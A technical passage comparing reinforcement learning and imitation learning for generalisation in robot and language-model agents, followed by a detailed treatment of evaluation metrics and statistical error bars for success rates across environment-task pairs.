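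In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) gave the two methods more similar experience to learn from. They let a pretrained robot policy practise many tasks in rounds and compared ways of learning from the resulting episodes. Filtered fine-tuning trains the policy to imitate only its own successful episodes. The alternatives train a critic on the experience and use it either to pick the best of several proposed actions or to update the policy.

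With enough variety in the training tasks, all of these methods improved success on unseen tasks, but those with a critic improved it much more. Updating the policy worked better than picking among its proposals. Filtered fine-tuning also learns from states that the agent reached by itself, so coverage of those states can't fully explain the critic methods' advantage. Judging how good each action was seems to help beyond copying successes. The comparison isn't perfectly equal, because each method collects different episodes once its policy begins to change.

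In reinforcement learning, an agent that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from, but imitation can fix this. In *SynthDemo-RL* (2026), reinforcement learning alone achieved some success on only 10 of 27 robot tasks that the starting model had never completed. Fine-tuning on synthetic demonstrations before reinforcement learning produced at least five successes in 50 attempts on each of 57 tasks. The fine-tuning cut success on one already solved task from 92% to 20%, but reinforcement learning brought it back to 92%. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) likewise reports that robot models trained by reinforcement learning on one task after another forgot little and kept their zero-shot abilities. For language models, the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes imitation followed by reinforcement learning as common practice, and Hu and colleagues used the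 same order.

### Language-model agents in new environments

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, fine-tuned language models with reinforcement learning in five text-based environments: an online shop (WebShop), a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), a household (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). They measured generalisation along three axes.

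Training on easy tasks transferred well to harder tasks in the same environment. In WebShop, training the larger of two models only on easy tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, compared with 81.4 when it was trained directly on the hard tasks. Training on easy tasks first and hard ones afterwards usually worked best.

**New environments.** Transfer was much weaker. The table gives the larger model's gains in points.

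| Environment used for training | Gain in that environment | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 57.9 | 4.8 |
| SearchQA | 14.9 | 5.9 |
| TextCraft | 47.3 | 6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 65.4 | 3.1 |
| BabyAI | 21.8 | −3.2 |

The averages also combine very different results. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, probably because both require good search queries, but training on BabyAI lowered it to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent came to depend on the list.

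**Training on several environments.** A model trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5 in TextCraft, compared with 80.9 after training on TextCraft alone, and its WebShop score barely changed. Training on all five environments in sequence worked about as well as mixing them. But adding an environment can lower scores in others. After training on TextCraft, the model scored 38.3 in WebShop, which it hadn't been trained on, and further training on BabyAI reduced this to 23.0.

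The experiments had no imitation baseline, so they can't show whether imitation or reinforcement learning generalises better. A new environment here also brings new tasks and new commands, which makes it a harder test than an unseen pairing of a familiar environment and a familiar task. The results do show that an agent can learn habits through practice that fit only the environment where it practised.

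### Coverage, exploration and alternative routes

Exploration could help by taking the agent to more states and by finding more than one way to succeed. All successful routes receive the same reward, or nearly the same if the reward favours speed, while behaviour cloning penalises any departure from the expert's route. An agent that has learned several routes can take another when one is blocked.

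*Many Ways to Succeed* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on two robot models. As reinforcement learning progressed, episodes became more alike overall, but the successful ones became more varied. The researchers then added a bonus for successes that differed from other attempts at the same task. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the bonus raised average success outside the training conditions from 48.1% to 53.4% for one model and from 71.1% to 73.1% for the other. On a real two-armed robot, success rose from 64% to 75%. Because the bonus directly rewards varied successes, this experiment is better evidence that alternative routes help than a comparison of PPO with cloning, though the gains in simulation are modest.

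The researchers also counted how often at least one of many attempts succeeded. Reinforcement learning had a large lead over supervised fine-tuning when the robot got a few attempts, but the lead narrowed when it got up to 256. Much of the benefit of reinforcement learning may therefore come from making an existing ability reliable.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) found something similar on unseen combinations of known parts, such as "jump twice and turn left" after training on each part in other commands. Rewarding a language model for a correct final answer, after imitation training, raised accuracy by about 1 to 7 points across four benchmarks. The gain was mainly in the model's first answer, and the two methods performed comparably when the model could try many times. Models trained by imitation tended to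 reproduce combinations that were frequent in training.

### When better demonstrations are enough

Other experiments contradict the view that imitation generalises poorly. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a language model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The model solved 98% of puzzles with the usual commands and none when the prompt gave them new names, such as "1" for "up". When the prompt gave the new names but the game still accepted only the old ones, the model solved 93%. It had learned to ignore the instructions because they never changed in training, just as an agent trained on a diagonal split can ignore its chore.

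Giving the commands random names during imitation training raised success with new names to between 84% and 92%, compared with 55% to 76% for reinforcement learning. The demonstrations came from a search algorithm, so the improvement didn't rely on earlier practice by another model. But the reinforcement learning baseline may have been weak. With a second language model, it solved only 43% of puzzles even with the usual commands, compared with 91% for imitation with random names. Lin and colleagues also chose which version of each model to report by its average score across the tests, which can inflate the results.

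Changing the representations a network learns can also improve imitation. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen et al., 2025) attributes part of behavioral cloning's difficulty with new combinations of state and goal to the network's internal representations. It adds a training objective that encourages similar representations for states that occur close together in time. Agents trained this way performed competitively on new combinations without using rewards.

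Variety may matter more than the number of demonstrations, which would help reconcile these findings with the robot results. Tens of thousands of paths from one motion planner repeat much the same behaviour, while random command names vary exactly what changes at test time. Practice produces some variety automatically, but a designer has to build it into demonstrations. Hu and colleagues added random perturbations to their behaviour cloning, which may have taught SynPo to get back on course and helped it generalise before any PPO training.

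Reinforcement learning doesn't make up for poorly chosen training tasks, though. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded language models for single operations on data structures, such as inserting or deleting an item. The models improved at single operations but gained little or nothing on sequences that mixed them. Rewarding whole sequences improved performance on those sequences and preserved or improved performance on single operations. Models trained by imitation also learned the sequences at the lengths used in training, but as the sequences grew longer, their accuracy fell more sharply than that of models trained by reinforcement learning.

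## Measuring success rate and accumulated reward

Success rate measures how often an agent completes its task, and accumulated reward measures the total reward it collects in an average episode. The two usually rise together, but they can rank two agents in opposite orders. Both depend on details like the time limit and the size of a penalty, so a score on unseen environment-task pairs is hard to interpret without knowing those details.

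### From one episode to a whole split

To score an agent on one pair, a researcher runs n episodes of it. Let Sᵢ be 1 if episode i ends in success and 0 otherwise, and let rᵢₜ be the reward at step t of that episode. For environment ε and task τ, the success rate and the accumulated reward are

SR(ε, τ) = (1/n) Σᵢ Sᵢ,

AR(ε, τ) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ rᵢₜ.

The score for a set of pairs P, such as all the unseen ones, is the average over its pairs:

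SR(P) = (1/|P|) Σ SR(ε, τ), and likewise for AR.

In GridWorld, Hu and colleagues ran 100 episodes on each environment-task pair. Kirk and colleagues define the average more generally, weighting each context by its probability. Equal weights are the usual choice, but they would be a poor one for a robot that had to fetch cups ten times as often as it closed fridges.

Averaging over episodes instead of pairs gives the same result only if every pair has the same number of episodes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90 of 100 episodes on one pair and 6 of 20 on another. The average over pairs is 60%, but the average over episodes is 80%. Averaging over groups of pairs can also change the result. *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 15.0% success on one set of held-out combinations, 4.4% on another and 7.7% on both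 sets combined. The plain average of the two sets' rates is 9.7%, so the harder set probably contains more combinations.

### What a GridWorld episode earns

Hu and colleagues give −0.01 for each step, another −0.01 for touching a wall, +1 for picking up a correct treasure and +10 for completing the task. A wrong pickup gives −10 and ends the episode. Otherwise the agent has 300 steps. If it never touches a wall, typical episodes earn the following:

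| Episode | Calculation | Accumulated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Success in 30 steps | 1 + 1 + 10 − 0.3 | 11.7 |
| Success in 200 steps | 1 + 1 + 10 − 2 | 10.0 |
| One correct treasure, then time runs out | 1 − 3 | −2.0 |
| No treasure, and time runs out | −3 | −3.0 |
| Wrong pickup after 10 steps | −10 − 0.1 | −10.1 |

How an episode ends affects the accumulated reward far more than how long it takes. The fourth line matches the average of about −3 for successor features, which suggests that the published rewards are undiscounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, a timeout would contribute only about −0.95.

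Hu and colleagues observe that the methods that eventually learned the tasks earned lower rewards at first than successor features, because they tried to pick up treasures and often chose the wrong one. Early in training, the successor features agent, which had given up, therefore ranked above the agents that were learning when measured by accumulated reward.

To catch such problems before training, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) recommends looking for indifference points, where a reward function values a gamble and a safer outcome equally, and asking whether people would agree. In GridWorld, suppose an agent either succeeds in 30 steps or picks up the wrong object after 10. It must succeed about a third of the time to earn more than an agent that never picks up anything. If someone would prefer a robot that succeeds a quarter of the time to one that wanders until time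 runs out, this reward function doesn't match their preferences.

### Two agents in opposite orders

Agent A succeeds in 60% of its episodes and picks wrongly in the rest. Agent B succeeds in 45% and runs out of time in the rest. With the values in the table, their accumulated rewards are

A: 0.60 × 11.7 + 0.40 × (−10.1) ≈ 3.0,

B: 0.45 × 11.7 + 0.55 × (−3.0) ≈ 3.6.

A's success rate is 15 points higher than B's, but B accumulates more reward. Which agent is better depends on how much harm a wrong pickup does in practice. B is the safer choice if the wrong treasure stands for the wrong medicine, and A is more useful if the robot can put the object back.

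The ranking by reward also depends on numbers that the designer chose:

- **The penalty.** If a wrong pickup cost 8 instead of 10, A would earn about 3.8 and lead on both metrics.
- **The time limit.** If the limit were 1,000 steps and B still completed no more tasks, each timeout would cost 10 and B's average would fall to about −0.2.
- **Discounting.** With a discount factor of 0.99, and the first treasure at step 15 of a successful episode, B's lead would grow from 0.6 to about 1.8. Most of the cost of a timeout comes late in the episode, where discounting makes it small.

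Hu and colleagues used that discount factor when they fine-tuned with PPO, so an agent's training objective can differ from the total reward in a results table. Reporting the share of episodes that end in success, timeout and wrong pickup would let readers apply their own penalties.

### When an episode counts as a success

A success rate needs a time limit too. Suppose an agent wanders through an unfamiliar maze, with a 1% chance of finishing at each step. It succeeds in about 40% of episodes with a limit of 50 steps, and about 95% with a limit of 300. A long limit can therefore hide an agent's failure to use what it learned about a maze, and make the gap between seen and unseen combinations look smaller than it would under a short one.

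The next decision is whether the agent has to recognise that it has finished. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) recommends requiring the agent to signal that it is done, and counting the episode as a failure if it doesn't, even if it passed right by the goal. The paper also recommends measuring distance along the shortest walkable path, because an agent on the wrong side of a wall may be close to the goal in a straight line but still have far to travel.

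*ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) counts a search for an object as successful if the agent deliberately stops near the object, in a place where it can physically stand, with the object in view. The paper suggests a radius of 1 metre as a starting point. An alternative visibility rule requires only that the agent could see the object by turning its camera, which is better suited to testing route-finding.

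The distance threshold for success varies widely. Song required a stop within 0.2 metres of the goal, while *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives 3 metres as typical for robots that follow spoken or written directions. The survey also defines an "oracle" success rate, which counts an episode as a success if the agent came within the threshold at any point. An agent with 70% oracle success and 40% ordinary success reaches the goal without stopping there in 30% of episodes.

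### Credit for coming close

When almost every episode fails, a success rate doesn't show which failures came close. *TAPE* (Pan, 2026) uses a row of 32 cells, each 0 or 1. The agent flips one cell at each step, a hidden rule then updates the whole row, and the goal is to make every cell 0. The test uses hidden rules that were absent from training, so it involves new environments rather than new combinations of familiar environments and tasks. Strict success requires all 32 cells to be 0, while "soft success" allows a chosen share of them to be wrong, so a threshold of 0.1 allows up to three wrong cells.

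An agent that comes close in this sense may not have been about to succeed. If three cells are wrong, the agent can't just flip them one by one, because the hidden rule changes the row after every flip. A soft score is more informative when the distance it uses reflects the remaining work, as walking distance does in a maze.

Pan's soft-success figures aren't reliable enough to compare methods. For one method, 13.2% of episodes on familiar rules reportedly ended within 0.1 of the goal, yet the average final distance is 0.927. If that many episodes had ended so close, the average couldn't exceed 0.88. For all seven methods, soft success is also about 1.8 times strict success on familiar rules and 1.5 times on new ones. Separate measurements would be unlikely to produce such consistent ratios.

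Tasks with two stages offer a more natural kind of partial credit. Zhang and colleagues trained robot policies on single subtasks and tested them on 19 ordered combinations, with 20 episodes of each. They report:

- ordered success, the share of episodes in which the robot completes both subtasks in the right order;
- success on each subtask separately;
- transition conversion, the share of episodes with a completed first subtask that go on to ordered success.

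Ordered success is the first subtask's success rate multiplied by the conversion rate, which is the share of completed first subtasks that lead to ordered success. The published percentages for the starting policy correspond to 133 completed first subtasks in 380 episodes, of which only 10 led to ordered success, so ordered success was 2.6% and conversion was 7.5%. Extra training from more varied starting positions raised the counts to 173 and 69, which brought ordered success to 18.2% and conversion to 39.9%. Ordered success rose nearly sevenfold, mainly because conversion rose fivefold. The test supplied the correct order and the moment to switch subtasks, so these figures don't measure whether the robot could work those out.

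A policy that completes the first subtask only in easy layouts may still have a high conversion rate, because the calculation excludes the hard layouts. Ordered success doesn't have this problem.

For longer sequences on a real robot, Zhang and colleagues measure mean progress through a list of milestones. A policy they fine-tuned on whole sequences averaged about 0.57 on the combinations it had trained on and 0.05 on combinations with no overlap. Mean progress on its own is ambiguous, because a score of 0.5 could come from a robot that finishes half its episodes or one that always gets stuck halfway.

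### Giving less credit for detours

Anderson and colleagues proposed success weighted by path length (SPL) as the main metric for navigation:

SPL = (1/N) Σᵢ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ).

N is the number of episodes, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path from start to goal in episode i, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. An agent can score an SPL of 0.5 by taking the shortest path but succeeding in only half the episodes, or by always succeeding but travelling twice as far as necessary. SPL is therefore most useful when reported with the success rate, as in Song's comparison of PPO with behaviour cloning.

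SPL penalises detours much more heavily than the GridWorld reward does. If the shortest route takes 30 steps, an agent that takes 60 loses half its SPL for that episode but only 0.3 of its 11.7 reward.

Batra and colleagues warn against comparing SPL between parts of a dataset whose shortest paths differ greatly in length. A 4-metre detour reduces the score to 0.67 on an 8-metre route, but only to 0.91 on a 40-metre route. If the unseen pairs have shorter routes than the seen ones, their SPL can be lower even though the agent navigates equally well.

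SPL does not penalize turning on the spot, so an agent can look all around before each move without lowering its score. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) objects that SPL does not penalize pausing either, and that the shortest path may be slow for a robot that has to take tight turns around obstacles. Its proposed metric, which weights success by completion time, is a better fit when time matters more than distance.

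### The seen-unseen gap and the ratio

The seen-unseen gap is SR(seen) − SR(unseen), and the ratio is SR(unseen) / SR(seen). For the five GridWorld methods after imitation learning, they are as follows:

| Method | Success on unseen pairs | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynPo | 82.1% | 1.2 | 0.99 |
| Concatenation | 66.1% | 2.9 | 0.96 |
| Task-only policy | 41.5% | 22.6 | 0.65 |
| Modules | 30.4% | 20.5 | 0.60 |
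| Successor features | 0.0% | 0.0 | undefined |

The zero gap for successor features is as uninformative as the zero gap that Kirk and colleagues expect from a policy that acts at random. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) also found small gaps for methods that generate their own practice levels, because these methods did poorly on both the original training levels and the test levels. They had still learned something, since they tended to do well on the kinds of level they had generated.

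Whether the modular network or the task-only policy ranks higher depends on the measure. The modular network loses fewer points on unseen pairs, but it started lower and keeps a smaller share of its success. Its results varied too much between training runs for the difference between the two methods to be meaningful, but the same reversal could happen with precise measurements.

Ratios have the opposite weakness near the top of the scale, where they can hide a large increase in failures. An agent whose success rate falls from 99% to 97% keeps 98% of that rate but fails three times as often. Some recent work reports a measure of retained performance alongside the scores. *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026), for example, reports success rate and SPL with a score for how well an agent maintains its navigation performance from a simple layout to a complex one.

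A gap can also appear when the agent generalises perfectly, if the seen and unseen sets contain different mixtures of tasks. In the four-kitchen grid, fetching and washing make up four of the six seen pairs but only four of the ten unseen ones. Suppose the agent succeeds 80% of the time at those two chores and 40% of the time at wiping the table and closing the fridge, in every kitchen. It then averages 67% on seen pairs and 56% on unseen pairs, a gap of 11 points. Calculating the gap separately for each chore and then averaging gives the correct gap of zero. Environments of unequal difficulty can distort the gap in the same way.

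Kirk and colleagues recommend judging methods mainly by test performance, with the gap between training and test performance as a supplement. The gap can help in choosing between methods with similar test performance, or when avoiding an unexpected drop after deployment matters more than getting the highest average.

### Rewards on different scales

A ratio of rewards has no clear meaning, because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. An agent that earns 3 on seen pairs and −3 on unseen ones has a ratio of −1. Adding 10 to every episode's reward would change the ratio to 0.54 without changing the agent's behavior.

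Averaging raw rewards is also unfair when tasks have different reward scales. Suppose one task gives 1 for delivering a cup and 0 otherwise, and another uses the GridWorld reward. Going from complete failure to complete success on the cup task adds 1 to the total over the two tasks, but so does turning about 7% of GridWorld episodes from timeouts into successes. The average therefore mostly measures performance on GridWorld.

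Reward scales can differ even within one kind of task. Song's PPO agent earned 2.5 for reaching the goal, plus 1 for each metre by which it shortened the remaining distance, minus a tiny time penalty. An agent that starts 2 metres away and reaches the goal earns about 4.5, while one that starts 10 metres away and gets stuck 1 metre short fails but earns about 9.

The usual remedy is to normalise each task's reward before averaging:

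normalised score = (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low).

R is the agent's accumulated reward, R_low is the reward of a weak reference such as a random policy, and R_high is the reward of a strong one such as an expert. With R_low = −3 and R_high = 11.7 in GridWorld, agent A scores 0.41 and agent B scores 0.45. B's score equals its success rate because each of its episodes ends in one of the two reference outcomes. Normalising puts the tasks on a common scale but doesn't remove the discrepancy between reward and success rate.

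Changing the references can change which of two agents has the higher average over several tasks, though not which scores higher on a single task. If the weak reference in GridWorld were an agent that always picks wrongly, R_low would be −10.1 and the range would grow from 14.7 to 21.8. Differences between agents in GridWorld would then count for a third less in the overall average. Conversely, when a task's two references are close together, dividing by the small range magnifies chance differences.

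A strong reference can also fall short of the best possible performance. Pan divides the strict success rate by the 18.7% achieved by a planner that knows the hidden rule, then multiplies by 100. Another method, which had to infer the rule, succeeded in 20.15% of episodes and so scored 108. Scores above 100 are possible because the planner looks only eight steps ahead and considers a limited number of action sequences.

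The planner's own score depends on which rules are in the test. In a smaller run with one episode for each of the 30 held-out rules, it succeeded on one of two stable rules, one of six periodic rules and none of the 22 chaotic ones. With this overall success rate of 6.7% as the reference, the same 20.15% would score about 300. Thirty episodes are too few to set a reference, but the difference supports Pan's advice to remeasure the planner's score whenever the mixture of rules or the time limit changes.

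Dividing the success rates on seen and unseen pairs by one shared reference leaves their ratio unchanged. Giving each pair its own reference can show whether a low success rate comes from poor generalisation or from a pair that is hard even for an expert, provided the reference policy is good enough to reveal the difference.

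## Sampling pairs and episodes

A success rate on unseen pairs is an estimate, because researchers run the agent for a limited number of episodes, sometimes on only some of the pairs. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in such an estimate. An interval of about two standard errors either side of the estimate usually covers the true value 95% of the time. The true value can mean the agent's average on exactly these pairs or its average across other kitchens and chores of the same kind, and the second is much harder to estimate.

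### Two protocols in one experiment

For the final GridWorld tables, Hu and colleagues ran 100 episodes on every pair, for a total of 25,600 on the 256 unseen pairs. For the learning curves, which track success during training, they sampled 100 pairs for each point and ran one episode on each to save computation.

If N episodes are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the standard error of the success rate is √(p(1 − p)/N). At 82% success:

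- final table: √(0.82 × 0.18 / 25,600) ≈ 0.0024, or 0.24 points;
- learning curve: √(0.82 × 0.18 / 100) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points.

SynPo's seen-unseen gap of 1.2 points is about three times its standard error under the final protocol. With only 100 episodes on seen pairs and 100 on unseen ones, the standard error would be about 5 points, too large to distinguish a gap of 1.2 from zero. Each curve averages three training runs, which reduces the sampling error of each plotted value to about 2.2 points if every run gets its own sample. Neighbouring values on a curve can still differ by several points when the agent hasn't changed.

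The success matrices give a rate for every pair of maze and task, but the number of runs behind each rate is less clear. Hu and colleagues describe the entries as averages over 100 runs, yet every entry is a multiple of 0.1. Averages over 100 runs would often be values like 0.87 or 0.43. Rounding could explain this, but the entries have two decimals, so ten runs per cell seems more likely.

### What ten runs can tell

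An agent with a true success rate of 26% on an environment-task pair would fail all ten runs about 5% of the time, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. A zero in the matrix is therefore weak evidence that SynPo cannot do that task in that maze.

The usual standard error is no help here, because with no successes it comes out as zero. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true rate that is compatible with the result, using the standard error which that true rate would imply. For k successes in n runs, with p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96, its two ends are

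[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which uses language models to set up robot training, lists the intervals for ten trials. Some of them are:

| Successes in ten | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 28% |
| 1 | 2% to 40% |
| 5 | 24% to 76% |
| 9 | 60% to 98% |
| 10 | 72% to 100% |

*RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for general-purpose robot policies, uses the simpler formula and gives ±19 points for ten episodes near 90% success, an interval that would extend to 109%. For conclusions about a single task, it recommends at least 100 episodes, which reduces the uncertainty at 50% success from about ±30 points to ±10.

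Comparing two policies takes even more trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Readers often can't tell how far short of this an experiment falls. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 state how many trials a success rate is based on.

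A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of trials. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17. If all success rates are assumed equally likely beforehand, there is still an 11% probability that the second policy is better. With the same success rates over 180 and 170 trials, that probability would be close to zero.

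### More pairs or more episodes

Suppose a researcher draws m pairs at random and runs n episodes on each. The measured average success rate varies for two reasons. Some pairs are harder than others, so the true success rate pᵢ varies between pairs, with variance B (for "between"). Episodes on the same pair also vary by chance. A single episode on pair i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and W (for "within") is the average of this variance over pairs.

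Averaging n episodes on a pair divides the luck by n but leaves the pair's difficulty alone, so the measured rate on one random pair has variance B + W/n. Averaging m independent pairs divides all of that by m:

Var(mean) = B/m + W/(mn).

Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, derive the same formula for robots that open, search and fill randomly configured IKEA shelves. They point out that the variance stays above B/m however often the robot tries the same m configurations.

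When each outcome is either success or failure, B and W add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall success rate, so with one episode per pair the formula becomes p(1 − p)/m. The 3.8 points for the learning curves include differences between pairs, but the 0.24 points for the final table do not.

SynPo's matrix for 40 seen pairs gives a rough estimate of B. If each cell holds ten runs, the 100 cells vary more than chance alone would produce, and the excess corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 points between pairs, including the seen ones. The table below assumes a standard deviation of 10 points and an overall success rate of 82%.

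| Pairs tested | Episodes on each | Total episodes | Standard error for these 256 pairs | Standard error for similar pairs in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 3.3 points | 3.4 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 3.8 points | 3.8 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.4 points | 1.5 points |
| 256 | 4 | 1,024 | 1.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 256 | 100 | 25,600 | 0.2 points | 0.7 points |

For a fixed total number of episodes, spreading them over more pairs always helps, because the within-pair term W/(mn) depends only on the total, while the between-pair term B/m shrinks as m grows. A hundred episodes on each of a hundred pairs therefore give a more precise estimate than a thousand episodes on each of ten pairs.

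Repeats make sense when switching to a new pair takes a lot of work. If preparing a pair takes as much work as running c episodes, the best number of episodes per pair is √(cW/B). With the values in the table and c = 10, that is about 12. If the pairs differed by 30 points instead of 10, the best number would be two or three. Repeats are also necessary to find out which pairs fail, since one episode gives very little information about a pair.

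Language-model researchers face the same choice between more questions and more answers per question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly across questions from 0 to 1. Answering each question twice cuts the variance by a third and answering it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when two language models answer the same questions, randomness in their answers usually contributes more to the uncertainty than the choice of questions, which makes repeats worthwhile. Whether this holds for robots in kitchens depends on how much the kitchens differ, so a small pilot run should estimate B and W first.

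### Describing a grid and predicting beyond it

If the researcher tests every unseen pair and wants the agent's average on exactly those pairs, the B term disappears, and only randomness within episodes remains. When the test samples m of M pairs without repeats, the B term is multiplied by 1 − m/M. The fourth column of the table uses this correction.

Wang compares the fixed case to a driving theory test whose questions are public, so only those questions matter. Miller instead treats the questions as a sample from a larger, unseen population. Both approaches are legitimate, but they need different error bars. The 0.24 points for GridWorld apply only to the 20 mazes and 20 tasks used. They don't show whether another 20 mazes would have given 82% or 75%.

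The distinction matters for close results such as those in THOR, where SynPo beat the task-only policy by 35.4% to 33.3% on 199 unseen pairs. If each pair had 100 episodes there too, the standard error of the difference is about 0.5 points, so the 2.1-point lead is clear for these pairs and these trained agents. But if SynPo's true advantage varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is about 1.5 points when the lead is used to predict results on similar pairs, and the lead could easily be chance. Variation between training runs would increase the standard error further.

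For SynPo, "beyond the grid" means repeating the whole experiment with other mazes and tasks of the same kind, because the finished agent has no embedding for a new maze and so cannot be tested in one. An error bar for how the result would vary across such repeats also assumes that the original mazes resemble a random draw. If someone picked them because they were interesting, no formula can estimate how well the result carries over.

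Papers seldom state which of the two they mean. One exception is *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (2026), a study of robot policies on seven tasks. Its statistical model includes differences between tasks, but the paper still warns against reading its main interval as a prediction for a new task.

### Pairs that share an environment or a task

The last column of the table treats pairs as independent, which they aren't. If kitchen 3 has a narrow doorway, the robot may do worse at every chore there. If washing a plate is hard, it is probably hard in most kitchens. A crossed model separates these effects. For environment ε and task τ, the true success rate is

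p(ε, τ) = μ + a(ε) + b(τ) + c(ε, τ).

Here μ is the overall average, a(ε) is the effect of the environment, b(τ) is the effect of the task, and c(ε, τ) is the interaction, meaning whatever is peculiar to that combination. Call the variances of the three effects V_E, V_T and V_I. If the researcher tests every cell of a grid n times, the variance of the average is

V_E/|E| + V_T/|T| + V_I/(|E||T|) + W/(|E||T|n).

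Adding more tasks does not reduce the V_E term. For example, testing a robot on a thousand chores in four kitchens still samples only four environments.

The unseen pairs leave holes in the grid. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, gives a version that allows for this. It weights V_E by the average number of tested pairs in the same row, counting from a randomly chosen pair, and V_T by the same number for columns. In GridWorld, both are about 13, so the variance is roughly

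(13V_E + 13V_T + V_I + W/n) / 256.

Suppose environments and tasks each account for 30% of B, and interactions between them account for the other 40%. The standard error for new mazes and tasks is then about 1.8 points. With the same 25,600 episodes, it was 0.7 points when treating the pairs as independent and about 0.2 points for this grid alone.

The 30% shares are guesses. In SynPo's matrix for 40 seen pairs, average success ranges from 81% to 97% across mazes and from 84% to 95% across tasks. Only the spread across mazes is somewhat larger than expected by chance, and ten mazes and ten tasks are too few to estimate either variance well.

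Ignoring shared effects can make the standard error much too small. Miller reports that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests language-model agents on office work, measured a correlation of 0.48 between trials of the same task. At that level, ten trials of one task estimate the overall average about as precisely as two trials of different tasks.

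### Resampling whole environments and tasks

The bootstrap estimates an error bar without needing the separate variances. It builds an artificial data set by drawing from the real one with replacement, recalculates the average, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the recalculated averages serves as the error. Drawing individual episodes or pairs would break up the rows and columns and miss the shared effects. Owen analyses a bootstrap that draws whole rows and whole columns instead. For GridWorld it would work like this:

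1. Draw 20 mazes from the 20 with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Draw 20 tasks in the same way, independently of the mazes.
3. Count each unseen pair as many times as its maze came up multiplied by the number of times its task came up. Seen pairs stay out.
4. Calculate the average success rate, then start again from step 1.

If a round draws maze 7 twice and "red, then blue" three times, that pair counts six times (two times three) in the round's average. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains this multiplication with a similar example, in which participants respond to words. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. To compare two methods, the researcher applies the same steps to the difference between their success rates in each cell.

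With the variances assumed above, Owen's formulas give an average error estimate of about 2.0 points for the bootstrap over rows and columns, compared with the correct figure of 1.8. This bootstrap overestimates the error slightly because it counts some of the noise more than once. Resampling single pairs would give about 0.7. Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap can be exactly right for crossed data, but a slightly wide interval is a much smaller problem than one less than half as wide as it should be.

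The method extends to grids with more axes, such as CompoSuite's arms, objects, obstacles and objectives. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) gives each level of each factor a random weight, then weights each observation by the product of its levels' weights. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the row-and-column bootstrap is valid as the numbers of rows and columns grow. That result gives little assurance with four robot arms, because resampling four arms can't show how a fifth would behave.

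### The same starting states for every method

Comparisons are more precise when researchers test every method on the same pairs from the same starting states. In a simulator, they can do this by reusing the evaluation seeds. In describing their evaluation, Hu and colleagues don't mention whether all methods got the same random positions for the agent and treasures.

Suppose two agents each run once from the same 100 starting states:

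| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 69 | 13 |
| A fails | 3 | 15 |

A succeeds 82 times and B 72 times. If the two agents had started from different states, the 10-point difference would have a standard error of 5.9 points, and the 95% interval would include zero. With shared states, the 84 episodes in which both agents succeeded or both failed don't help show which is better, and the standard error falls to 3.9 points. McNemar's exact test uses only the 16 disagreements, which split 13 to 3 in A's favor. If neither agent were better, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen about 2% of the time.

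*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses this test for language-model agents, along with a bootstrap that resamples tasks and keeps the two agents' results on each task paired. It also reports a rerun of one unchanged agent on the same tasks three days later. The difference between the two runs was zero, with an interval of about 7 points either way, so a difference of a few points between two agents on that test would be weak evidence that one is better.

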